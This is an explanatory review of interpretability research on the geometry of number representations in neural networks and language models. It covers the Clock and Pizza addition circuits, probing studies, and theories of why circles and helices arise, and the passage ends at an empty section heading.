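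### Clock and Pizza

Networks that represent numbers on a circle can still add them in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the method above the Clock and found a second method, the Pizza, that starts from the same kind of circle.

The Clock has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Attention can compute these products because it multiplies the information from one token by a weight that depends on the tokens. Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59. In one network, they fixed all the attention weights at a constant, so that attention could only add the two embeddings. That network still learned circles and reached 100 per cent accuracy.

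The Pizza uses the average of the two embeddings, which is the midpoint of the straight line between them. To find where it lies, write s = w(a+b)/2 and d = w(a−b)/2, so that wa = s + d and wb = s − d. By the angle-addition identity, cos(s+d) + cos(s−d) = 2 cos s cos d, because the two sine products cancel. In the same way, sin(s+d) + sin(s−d) = 2 sin s cos d. Halving both gives

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

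The midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite if the first factor is negative. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network still has to double the angle, and it can do so approximately with absolute values. From a midpoint (x, y) it computes |x| − |y| and (|x+y| − |x−y|)/√2. This works because |cos t| − |sin t| never differs from cos 2t by more than 0.17. Absolute values are easy for these networks, whose neurons apply a ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The score for each answer c is then roughly

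|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)),

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are.

On a clock face, with n = 12 and 30 degrees per number, 8 sits at 240° with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 sits at 180° with coordinates (−1, 0). For 8 + 6, the Clock's products give (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°, so the answer is 2. The Pizza's midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), at 210°. The absolute-value formulas turn it into (0.32, 0.61), at 63°, and the nearest number is again 2. The table uses the two score formulas to compare four sums that equal 2 modulo 12.

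| Sum | Places apart on the circle | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza algorithm fails on 10 + 4 because the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. All six opposite pairs share that midpoint but have different sums. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but modulo 59 the factor still falls to 0.03 for numbers 29 places apart.

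A second circle with doubled angles can fix this. On that circle, 10 and 4 are both at 240°, so their midpoint is also at 240°, and the opposite direction is 60°, the right answer. Zhong and colleagues found three main circles in the network with constant attention, each paired with a doubled-angle circle. The network scored 32.8 per cent with one circle, 91.4 per cent with three and 100 per cent with all six.

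"The Clock and the Pizza" gives strong evidence that its network with constant attention uses the Pizza. With one circle kept at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. A second measure, "distance irrelevance", divides the variation in the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b by the variation across all pairs. It was 0.17 in this network and 0.85 in one with ordinary attention. In a series of networks with increasingly strong attention, the switch from the Pizza to the Clock was fairly abrupt, and wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched.

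Circles were also less common than these two examples suggest, and a cyclic task doesn't guarantee a clean one. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34 per cent met Zhong and colleagues' standard for circular embeddings, and the share was between 6 and 12 per cent for those with two to four layers. Some of the others had embeddings along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. The standard is strict, though, because it requires the four largest principal components to be almost pure waves. A network that mixes two circles in one component would fail it.

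### The torus and the disc

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are separate circuits. They compared four network designs, all adding modulo 59. Two were Zhong and colleagues' transformers, one with constant attention and one with learned attention. The other two had no attention. One added the embeddings of a and b before the feed-forward layer, and the other joined them end to end into one vector.

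They grouped the first-layer neurons by dominant frequency and, within each group, used the neurons' values before the ReLU as coordinates. Each pair (a, b) then gives one point, so the 59² = 3,481 pairs form a cloud whose shape they could examine. Each point represents two numbers, so the natural intrinsic dimension is two.

Their proof assumes "simple" neurons, each of which computes cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ) with its own phases φ and ψ. Expanding this with the angle-addition identity gives

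cos φ·cos(wa) − sin φ·sin(wa) + cos ψ·cos(wb) − sin ψ·sin(wb).

Every neuron in the group is therefore a weighted sum of cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). Together, these four quantities trace a torus, with one angle for each number. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the weights on a and b match, so the neurons depend only on cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and they fill a disc, which is a flattened torus. Flattening merges (a, b) with (b, a), which is harmless because the sums are equal, but it also pushes pairs with opposite angles together at the centre, even when their sums differ.

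The theorem also assumes that the two phases follow the same distribution and vary continuously across neurons. It has only two cases, equal and unequal phases, so neurons with nearly equal phases formally give a torus, though one so flat that it looks like a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues correctly stress that the Clock's circle of sums cannot occur under these assumptions. But the assumption of simple neurons already excludes the Clock from this layer, because a simple neuron adds a function of a to a function of b and contains no products.

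The argument therefore depends on whether real neurons are simple. McCracken and colleagues found that simple neurons fit the first layer very well. In networks without attention, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent across a wide range of training settings when they replaced neurons with fitted waves. With learned attention, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some first-layer neurons also contain a term in a + b, as the Clock requires. Nanda and colleagues had found products in most neurons, but they measured values after the ReLU, which itself creates products. The two accounts may therefore conflict less than they seem.

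Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues identified the shapes using topological data analysis, which detects features that survive bending and stretching. Betti numbers count these features. The first counts separate pieces, the second counts loops that cannot shrink to a point, and the third counts enclosed cavities. A disc has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). PCA alone can't separate a disc from a circle, since both occupy two dimensions. A finite set of points has no loops of its own, so they used persistent homology, which joins points at steadily larger distances and records the range of distances over which each hole lasts.

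They computed Betti numbers for 100 training runs of each model. In the first layer, the three designs that add embeddings or use attention mostly gave discs, while the design that places embeddings side by side gave a torus. The logits of all four approximated a circle. The method classified some logits as discs, but in the cases the researchers checked by hand, it had missed a small hole. They also ran PCA on two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one Clock and one Pizza. Two components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in both, so the network labelled Clock has a Pizza-like disc in its first layer.

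Another comparison looked at which pair (a, b) activates each neuron most. The main text reports 703 networks in total, but the appendices report 703 for each of the four designs. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the two attention designs differed by 0.02 to 0.03, and each differed from the side-by-side design by 0.17 to 0.20. But the two attention designs differed by 0.78 on one of Zhong and colleagues' measures, which tests whether the output responds equally to changes in the embeddings of a and b. An appendix concludes that both are "far from vector addition". The measure of how the output responds covers the whole network, while the disc describes only the first layer.

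The evidence supports a shared first-layer shape but does not show that the Clock never occurs. The abstract of a related paper by the same group, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, gives what seems a better description: Pizza-like neurons appear in the first layer of both attention designs, and Clock-like products appear in later layers and the logits.

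Other work supports the idea that the shape depends on how the two numbers enter the network. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that a two-layer network with separate weights for each input learns independent phases, which is the condition for a torus. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) also fed the two numbers in side by side, modulo 31, and tried many training methods. Distance irrelevance was above 0.97 in every network that generalized, so none of them used the Pizza. Judged by the strength of the neurons' outgoing weights, their standard method spread the computation across the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 first-layer neurons. A variant that gave every neuron an equally strong learning signal raised this to about 254 without changing the periodic computation, which is a good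 reason to study the shape the neurons form together rather than single neurons. They also found that the Clock formula explains 81 per cent of the variance in a perfect Pizza's logits, so a fairly good fit to one formula is weak evidence against the other.

### From remainders to decimal sums

Ordinary addition does not wrap around as modular addition does. The sum 60 + 70 is 17 modulo 113, but a language model has to answer 130. A model that adds with circles therefore also needs to represent the size of the sum, such as with a straight coordinate. Last digits do add modulo 10, so a circle of period 10 could supply them using either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. A circle of period 100 would give the last two digits, including any carry from the ones to the tens, but its neighbouring answers are only 3.6 degrees apart.

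Results from the small networks also can't explain why language models use the periods they do. Modulo a prime, changing the frequency only reorders the numbers around the circle, so no frequency has an advantage, and a network can learn a period like 113/14. The periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted in language models suit decimal notation. Training also differs, since Nanda and colleagues' network was trained only on sums, repeated thousands of times, while a language model is trained on text in which numbers appear as dates, prices and page numbers. Nanda and colleagues caution that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues list their restriction to modular addition as a limitation.

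The most transferable finding is that the same circular embeddings can support more than one way of adding. Kantamneni and Tegmark use the Clock to explain addition in language models, and Goodfire's *neural geometry* (2026) describes a module in Llama 3.1 8B that adds by manipulating circular representations. In both cases, the circles alone don't determine the method. The two numbers are at different tokens in a language model, so attention has to bring them together. If attention writes both into the same directions, they should form a disc, and the model should be weakest on pairs opposite each other on a circle, such as last digits five apart on the circle of period 10, unless other circles compensate. If it writes them into separate directions, they should form a torus, and the model should not have this weakness.

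## Shapes found by probing pretrained language models

Researchers studying a pretrained language model start from its activations and look for the shape that its representations of numbers form. They have reported straight lines, compressed lines and circles, sometimes in the same model.

### A line for size

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave 9,000 addition questions, with numbers of two to ten digits, to Llama 2 (7B and 13B) and Mistral 7B. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict a number from the activation at its last digit. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer did no better, so the researchers concluded that the models encode values linearly or nearly so.

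The probes predicted log₂ of the number, because the values ranged too widely for ordinary regression. The log scale compresses larger numbers, so the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) uses the same target. These probes show that a straight direction tracks the size of a number, but not that the numbers are evenly spaced along it.

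A high correlation is also easy to reach with this data, because all nine lengths were equally common and a number's length almost determines its logarithm. If the numbers of each length are spread evenly, a probe that detects only the number of digits explains about 99 per cent of the variance. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the predictions fell into horizontal bands, one for each length, and by layer 10 they lay close to the true values. Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to predict a random number of the same length, and these probes had larger errors than those trained to predict the real numbers. This is better evidence than the correlation that the activations hold more than length. Still, at every layer fewer than half the predictions came within 1 per cent of the true value, so the line gives only a number's rough size.

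### Compressed spacing

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) measured the spacing without a logarithmic target. They prompted six models to repeat numbers from 1 to 20 and numbers close to 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten. They then projected the activations onto the first PCA direction and reported results for the layer where it explained the largest share of the variation (31 to 60 per cent).

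Their index β describes how the steps between successive powers of ten change along that direction. On a linear scale, each step is ten times as long as the one before, so β is 10. On a logarithmic scale, the steps are equal, so β is 1. A value below 1 means even stronger compression. As a control, they used strings of random letters with the same token lengths as the numbers. They also repeated the analysis with partial least squares (PLS), a supervised method for finding the direction that best tracks the numbers' values. In the table, "order" is the rank correlation between position and value under PCA.

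| Model | Order, numbers | Order, letters | β for numbers, PCA | β for numbers, PLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.56 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 0.57 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

PCA gives roughly logarithmic or stronger compression in every model, but the letter strings weaken this result. In Pythia, they are nearly as well ordered as the numbers and have almost the same β (0.53), so input length could produce the whole pattern. Mistral's spacing also depends on the choice of direction. It is logarithmic under PCA and wider than even spacing under PLS, although the PLS estimate is very uncertain. AlQuabeh and colleagues prefer PCA because the target values influence the direction that PLS selects,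 but PCA selects the direction of greatest variation, which may not be the one that encodes value.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared distances between whole activations, which does not require choosing a direction. The activations for each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 were averaged over five short sentences. In the later half of Llama 3 8B's layers, the distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with differences between the numbers' logarithms, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for differences between the numbers themselves. A logarithmic scale also fitted better than a linear one at every layer tested in Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, though less closely in Qwen. Llama 3's tokenizer encodes 25 of the 26 numbers as single tokens, so length in tokens cannot explain its result.

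This is the best evidence for compression, but the choice of numbers made circles hard to detect. Sixteen of the 26 numbers end in 0, and 15 is the only number above 10 that doesn't, so a circle of period 10 would place most of them at one point. Cacioli planned to look for periodic structure only if the smooth curves fitted badly, and they never did. Cacioli also presents the result as settling a conflict with Zhu and colleagues, describing them as favouring a linear target. But Zhu and colleagues used log₂ throughout, so the two results conflict less than Cacioli suggests.

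### One circle per digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, first examined the mistakes Llama 3 8B made on 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals below 1,000. Most of the wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last. They argue that if the model added numbers as positions on a line, noise would produce near misses, such as 834 instead of 833, more often than distant errors, such as 633. A larger gap between two numbers also gave the model no clear advantage in comparing them. It was right on 94 per cent of pairs that differed only in the units digit, 97 per cent for the tens digit and 92 per cent for the hundreds digit.

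The argument counts against a model that relies on a line alone, but it doesn't show that language models represent each digit separately. A model that combined a line with a circle of period 10 would also make errors that are multiples of 10 whenever the circle gave the right last digit and the line gave a slightly wrong size.

Levy and Geva trained a linear probe for each decimal digit to place that digit on a circle with ten positions. They used the numbers up to 2,000 and held out 200 for testing. Averaged over layers from the third onwards, the probes read every digit correctly for 91 per cent of held-out numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. Llama 3 receives 375 as a single token, so the input does not separate its digits. Probes for most other number bases scored 16 per cent or less. Base 5 scored 67 and 72 per cent in the two models, which Levy and Geva do not explain.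 A probe that placed all 2,000 values on a single circle gave the right number at most 1 per cent of the time.

The digit circle for the units digit is the same as the circle of period 10. For the tens digit, the probes cannot distinguish a digit circle from a circle of period 100 for the whole number. The numbers 20 to 29 all sit at 72 degrees on a digit circle, but spread from 72 to 104.4 degrees on a circle of period 100. However, a linear probe can rotate the circle back by 16.2 degrees, which puts all ten numbers between 55.8 and 88.2 degrees. All ten are then closer to 72 degrees than to any other digit's position, so the probe reads the tens digit correctly. Numbers at the ends of the range, such as 20 and 29, are only 1.8 degrees from being misread, so errors should cluster there if the circle has period 100.

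Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama 3 8B uses these circles. For prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they moved the activation at layer 3 to the opposite side of one digit's circle. Flipping the tens digit should change 375 to 325. The model gave the exact intended answer in 15 per cent of trials for the hundreds digit, 10 per cent for the tens and 15 per cent for the units. Including near misses, such as a changed digit that was off by one, raised the shares to 47, 50 and 50 per cent. A comparable shift along a straight direction gave the exact answer less than 1 per cent of the time.

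The circles therefore affect the output, but the exact edit fails in at least 85 per cent of cases. Levy and Geva suggest the model may hold the number in a second form, or may pass some information on before layer 3. The edit also does not show whether the tens digit has its own circle or the whole number lies on a circle of period 100, because adding 50 to the number adds 5 to its tens digit, which is half a turn around either circle.

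### Recovering exact values

A line and a single large circle both recover exact values poorly, but a combination of waves does much better. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) built a probe that gives each value from 0 to 999 a score made of sine waves and predicts the value with the highest score. The waves' frequencies, heights and starting points are learned from data. This scoring resembles the scoring step in the small networks that add by rotation.

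They tested six models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families on numbers in ordinary sentences about times, sums, medicine and cooking, and held out some numbers for testing. In most cases the probe recovered the exact value more than 90 per cent of the time. Results were weakest mainly in the first and last layers. Linear probes like those of Zhu and colleagues did worse in the same experiment. The models therefore encode values much more precisely than linear probes suggest, at least for numbers that fit in one token. For longer numbers, the piece just before the last token could also be recovered from that token with 99 per cent accuracy, but almost nothing of the fifth piece back could be.

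Štefánik and colleagues also compared the token embeddings of eight models. The distances between number tokens matched across models more closely than the distances between random tokens did. When they ranked the frequencies in each model's number embeddings by strength, all eight models had the same top 63. They chose 63 because it was the largest cutoff that gave perfect agreement, so the perfect score is partly a result of that choice. The agreement is still far beyond chance, since a thousand numbers allow about 500 frequencies.

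### Whether the shape depends on the task

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) asked in *The Representational Geometry of Number* whether a model represents a number the same way when it counts, compares, adds or judges parity. They studied the numbers 1 to 9 in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math, using five sentences for each task. For each pair of tasks, they measured how much of the variation in one task's representations lay along the main directions of the other's. In Qwen2.5-Math, this overlap was usually below 0.2, but it reached 0.36 to 0.42 between the tasks about the number before and the number after.

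The arrangement of the numbers was much more similar across tasks than the directions were. After Hu and colleagues rotated and rescaled one task's nine points to match another's, the average mismatch was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers. Linear combinations of the activations in two tasks also typically correlated at 0.80 to 0.90. However, this correlation can be high when there are few data points relative to the number of dimensions, and they report a shuffled baseline only for the mismatch. The low overlap between directions is also hard to interpret, because each task has its own sentences and the wording alone could move activations into different directions.

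In Qwen2.5-Math, the direction separating odd from even numbers is nearly perpendicular to the direction for size, at 88.8 degrees, mostly because of which numbers were used. The odd numbers from 1 to 9 and the even numbers from 2 to 8 both average 5, so the two groups don't differ in average size. For primes, the angle is 68.8 degrees, which fits the fact that primes in this range are smaller on average than composite numbers.

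*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) compares seven candidate shapes, mostly for dates, times and durations, in models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The candidates include evenly spaced and logarithmic lines, semicircles, circles and separate clusters. The researcher first writes down the distances that a shape implies. For a circle, with dates mapped to fractions of a year, the distance between two dates a fraction δ apart (the short way round) is 2 sin(πδ). The method then finds the linear projection into three dimensions that best reproduces those distances, and measures the remaining error on held-out examples.

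With the same context, dates formed a circle when the question was who did something first, but clusters when the question was who was born in a given season. Durations fitted a logarithmic line best, but Tiblias and colleagues caution that their duration labels were themselves logarithmically spaced, so the compression may come from the data. Several shapes often scored almost equally well. To distinguish between them, the researchers resampled the data 500 times and tested whether the rankings differed. But resampling adds no new observations, so even a tiny, unimportant difference can become statistically significant.

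They also found that adding noise to the activations in a two-dimensional subspace identified by their method lowered accuracy, while the same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model therefore needs something in that two-dimensional subspace, but this test can't show which shape matters, because noise damages a line as easily as a circle.

### Lines and circles in the same vectors

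A representation with a straight part and a periodic part contains both a line and a circle. A small helix shows how. Let the number n have the coordinates

h(n) = (n/10, cos(36°·n), sin(36°·n)).

The number 27 then sits at (2.7, −0.31, −0.95), 28 at (2.8, 0.31, −0.95) and 37 at (3.7, −0.31, −0.95). A probe that reads only the first coordinate finds a line, with 27 next to 28, while one that reads the other two finds a circle, with 27 and 37 at the same point. Both shapes are correct projections of one curve, just as a spring looks like a wave from the side and a circle from the end.

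The same holds for Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix with four periods. A probe w returns the dot product

w·h(n) = (w·c)n + Σ [(w·a_T)cos(2πn/T) + (w·b_T)sin(2πn/T)].

A probe w that is perpendicular to every a_T and b_T but not to c returns only the linear term. Two probes that are perpendicular to c and to the vectors of all periods but one return the circle for that remaining period. Such probes exist as long as no vector in the formula is a linear combination of the others (excluding the sine term of period 2, which is zero). Mistral 7B, which both teams studied, can therefore contain both Zhu and colleagues' line and Levy and Geva's circle for the last digit. The combination of line and circles also explains why Štefánik and colleagues could recover exact values where a line alone could not.

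A straight coordinate that grows evenly does not explain logarithmic spacing. The two are hard to tell apart over a narrow range, since a logarithmic curve between 1900 and 2000 departs from a straight line by less than 1 per cent of its total rise, but they differ greatly between 1 and 1,000. A wave with a long period can also look like compression, because a sine curve flattens as it approaches its peak. There isn't enough evidence to explain Cacioli's result this way, and none of these probing studies compared an even and a logarithmic coordinate after allowing for circles.

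AlQuabeh and colleagues also found that models differ in how strongly they compress numbers, while Štefánik and colleagues describe number representations as almost universal. Both could be true, because the first result concerns the spacing of activations in context and the second mainly concerns distances and frequencies in token embeddings, but nobody has measured both in the same models. It is also unclear why Hu and colleagues found such different directions for different tasks when one of Štefánik and colleagues' probes worked across many contexts and layers. A small shared set of directions could carry the value while the wording of the task causes most of the variation. However, probes that Štefánik and colleagues trained only on arithmetic prompts transferred poorly to ordinary sentences, which suggests that context matters.

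### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. In Zhu and colleagues' addition questions, probes could read the first number from any later token, including ordinary words. But when the researchers replaced the activations at those words with ones from a question containing 9999, the answer barely changed, except at the final token, where the model seems to store its result. Cacioli found a similar mismatch between what probes find and what the model uses in Llama 3 8B. At layer 5, shifting activations along the direction for size affected comparisons about four times as much as random shifts did. The ratio was only 1.2 at layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest. Later layers might use size in a way that a shift along one direction doesn't affect, so this result doesn't prove that the pattern has no function.

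A probe can also do the arithmetic itself. If an activation has one straight coordinate for a and another for b, a linear probe trained to predict a + b can succeed by adding the two coordinates, even if the model never adds them. If the coordinates are logarithmic, adding them gives the logarithm of a × b. Probing results are therefore harder to interpret for answers than for inputs. In one of Štefánik and colleagues' tests, the model got 5.9 per cent of divisions right, yet a probe at some layer recovered the correct result in 94.4 per cent of the cases the model got wrong. The model may have computed the quotient and failed to output it, or the probe may have derived it from the two inputs.

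A linear probe with enough input dimensions can fit labels that have no connection to the activations. Cacioli's probe had 4,096 inputs and only 26 numbers to fit, so it matched them perfectly at every layer. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this problem. The researcher gives each word a random label, keeps that label wherever the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. For numbers, a control task might label 27 as 641 and 28 as 90 in every sentence. The probe can succeed only by memorizing the labels. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and a probe with low selectivity is weak evidence about the model.

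Tiblias and colleagues ran a comparable control by randomizing the labels for durations. Their score for a straight-line fit, where higher is better, fell from between 2.2 and 2.6 to about 0.5 in all three models. Hu and colleagues shuffled numbers for the same purpose in their comparison of arrangements. Zhu and colleagues drew a new random number for every question, so their control measures what a probe can predict from length, not how much it can memorize. AlQuabeh and colleagues' letter strings also test for length. Levy and Geva, and Štefánik and colleagues, tested their probes on numbers absent from training, which guards against memorization because a memorized label doesn't help with a new number.

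A probe's failure is not conclusive either, because the probe may be designed for the wrong shape. Štefánik and colleagues compared their wave-based probe with TunedLens, a general tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into predictions of the next token. TunedLens recovered earlier pieces of a long number at most half the time and only from the two preceding tokens, while the wave-based probe recovered the immediately preceding piece with 99 per cent accuracy.

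## Why numbers end up on curves, in theory and in controlled pretraining

Researchers can find a shape by probing a trained model, but probing doesn't show how the shape arose. One possible source is the training text. If words for nearby values appear in similar contexts, training should give them similar vectors. Another is the task, because a model that has to add may need to arrange numbers in a way that makes adding easy. Most of the mathematical theory concerns text. Controlled pretraining, in which researchers train the same model repeatedly and change one thing at a time, provides evidence about both sources.

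### Distance along a concept

Modell and colleagues relate the similarity of two vectors to the distance between the values they encode. This distance, d, could be the difference between two years, for example. They scale every vector to length 1 and measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Their assumption is that, for nearby values z and z′,

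cosine similarity of φ(z) and φ(z′) = g(d²),

where g is a smooth function that starts at 1 and decreases near zero.

It follows that lengths along the curve are proportional to lengths along the concept. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For a small step, g(d²) is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the squared distance is about −2g′(0)d² and the step has length √(−2g′(0))·d. The multiplier is the same everywhere on the curve, so adding up many small steps gives

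length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length along the concept.

The curve can bend in any way that preserves these lengths.

When Modell and colleagues tested this on the twentieth-century years in GPT-2-small, recent years were further apart along the curve than earlier ones, so distances were not proportional to differences in years. They then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, and the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose this formula after the simpler one had failed, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

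The theory doesn't determine which distance a model uses, and for whole numbers the ordinary difference between them may be the wrong one. If a model has a strong coordinate for parity, its representation of 27 can be more similar to that of 29 than to that of 28. Modell and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher has to propose the distance.

### From co-occurrence to waves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the similarities from text. Their theory covers word embeddings such as word2vec, which learn one fixed vector per word from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j appear together, and P_i and P_j their overall frequencies. The matrix

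M_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i·P_j)]

is positive for words that appear together more often than chance and negative for those that do so less often. Training gives the words vectors whose dot products approximately reproduce M. The principal components of these vectors come from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue.

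The main assumption is translation symmetry, which means that M_ij depends only on the distance between the two values. April and June, for example, should appear together as often, relative to chance, as September and November. The assumption described months and years well in Wikipedia text. For a cycle such as the months, translation symmetry makes M a circulant matrix, in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place.

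A small example shows why waves appear. Take every second month, which gives six evenly spaced points on a ring. Suppose M is 1 for a month with itself, 0.5 for neighbours, 0.2 for months two places apart and 0.1 for opposite months. The first two rows are

1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5

0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2.

A cosine wave that makes one turn around the ring has the values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying the first row by these values, entry by entry, and summing gives 1.2, and doing the same with the second row gives 0.6. These results are 1.2 times the wave's first two values, and the other rows follow the same pattern, so the wave is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.2.

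The general proof uses the angle-addition identity that also explains the Clock. Let C(s) be the entry for two values s places apart, and let the wave have the value cos(θj) at place j. Row i of the product is then

Σ C(s)·cos(θ(i+s)) = cos(θi)·Σ C(s)cos(θs) − sin(θi)·Σ C(s)sin(θs),

where s runs once around the ring. The last sum is zero because C(s) = C(−s) while the sine changes sign. What remains is the original wave multiplied by λ = Σ C(s)cos(θs). The same steps work for a sine wave, with the same λ. The wave must complete a whole number of turns so that its two ends meet.

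| Turns around the ring | Eigenvalue | Place in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | The same for every month, so centring removes it |
| 1 | 1.2 | A circle of radius 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.4 | A circle of radius 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.3 | A single coordinate, ±0.22 |

Slow waves have the largest eigenvalues because C is largest for close neighbours, and a slow wave hardly changes between them, so the terms of the sum reinforce one another. PCA ranks components by eigenvalue, so a two-dimensional plot shows the slowest wave as a circle. The faster waves appear as ripples in further dimensions.

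In Wikipedia, M falls roughly exponentially with the distance between two months or two years. Karkada and colleagues calculated the whole curve for this case. The wave of frequency k has a size proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²k²), where σ is the distance over which M falls by a factor of about 2.7. Years don't form a cycle, so their waves don't have to complete whole turns, and the two slowest form an open arch. These predictions matched the word embeddings they trained on Wikipedia and, less exactly, activations in Google's Gemma 2 2B. In the word embeddings, the curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that the symmetry breaks.

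The circle of months doesn't depend on the months appearing together. Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry of M to the chance level and recomputed the embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to words such as "ski" and "beach", whose use also varies with the season. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

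A linear probe can read a number's size from an embedding that contains only waves, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, as in an ordinary Fourier series. On a ring cut open at one point, the five slowest pairs of waves explain about 89 per cent of the variance in position. A successful probe for size therefore doesn't prove that the model has a separate linear coordinate for size.

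Karkada and colleagues tested months, years and the positions of US states, but not arithmetic. Their theory also doesn't cover a pattern in Gemma 2 2B. Years with the same final digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, had similar activations because the model reads each digit as a separate token.

### The horseshoe objection

Waves in a PCA plot are weak evidence about a model, because almost any smoothly varying quantity produces them. Statisticians ran into this problem long before language models. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) studied 669 votes by 401 members of the 2005 US House of Representatives. They measured the distance d between two members by how often they disagreed, then replaced it with 1 − e^(−d), which gives large distances less influence. Multidimensional scaling, a method that places points so that their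 distances match a given table, produced two horseshoes, one for each party.

Diaconis and colleagues showed that a horseshoe appears when the points have a hidden order, such as from left to right, and only the distances between near neighbours are reliable. Political opinion therefore need not be curved to produce one. If every distance were exact, the method would return a straight line. Ecologists see the same arch when they compare the species at sites along a slope or a shore.

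Maxwell Shinn showed in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) that smooth data with no oscillation can have oscillating principal components. In a commentary, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording add that dimensionality reduction optimizes particular statistical features of the data, which may not match the most intuitive explanation.

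The curves are real even if the objection holds. PCA only rotates and projects the vectors, so an arch in the plot means that the vectors do bend. But this doesn't show that the concept is cyclic or that the model computes with waves. The better evidence for Karkada and colleagues' theory comes from results that smoothness alone doesn't determine, such as the relative sizes of the waves and the return of the circle of months after they removed the month–month entries.

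Smoothness also fails to predict the periods that researchers find for numbers. Suppose M falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every ten steps between two whole numbers on a long ring. The formula for λ then gives these eigenvalues:

| Period | 100 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 14.4 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

Period 10 lies on a smooth slope between periods 9 and 11, with no spike. Period 2, the fastest wave possible on whole numbers, is almost 300 times weaker than period 100. For M to produce a spike at period 10, numbers ten apart would have to appear together more often than numbers nine or eleven apart. The general theory allows this, because the derivation works for any function C of distance, but doesn't predict it.

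### Spikes without separable remainders

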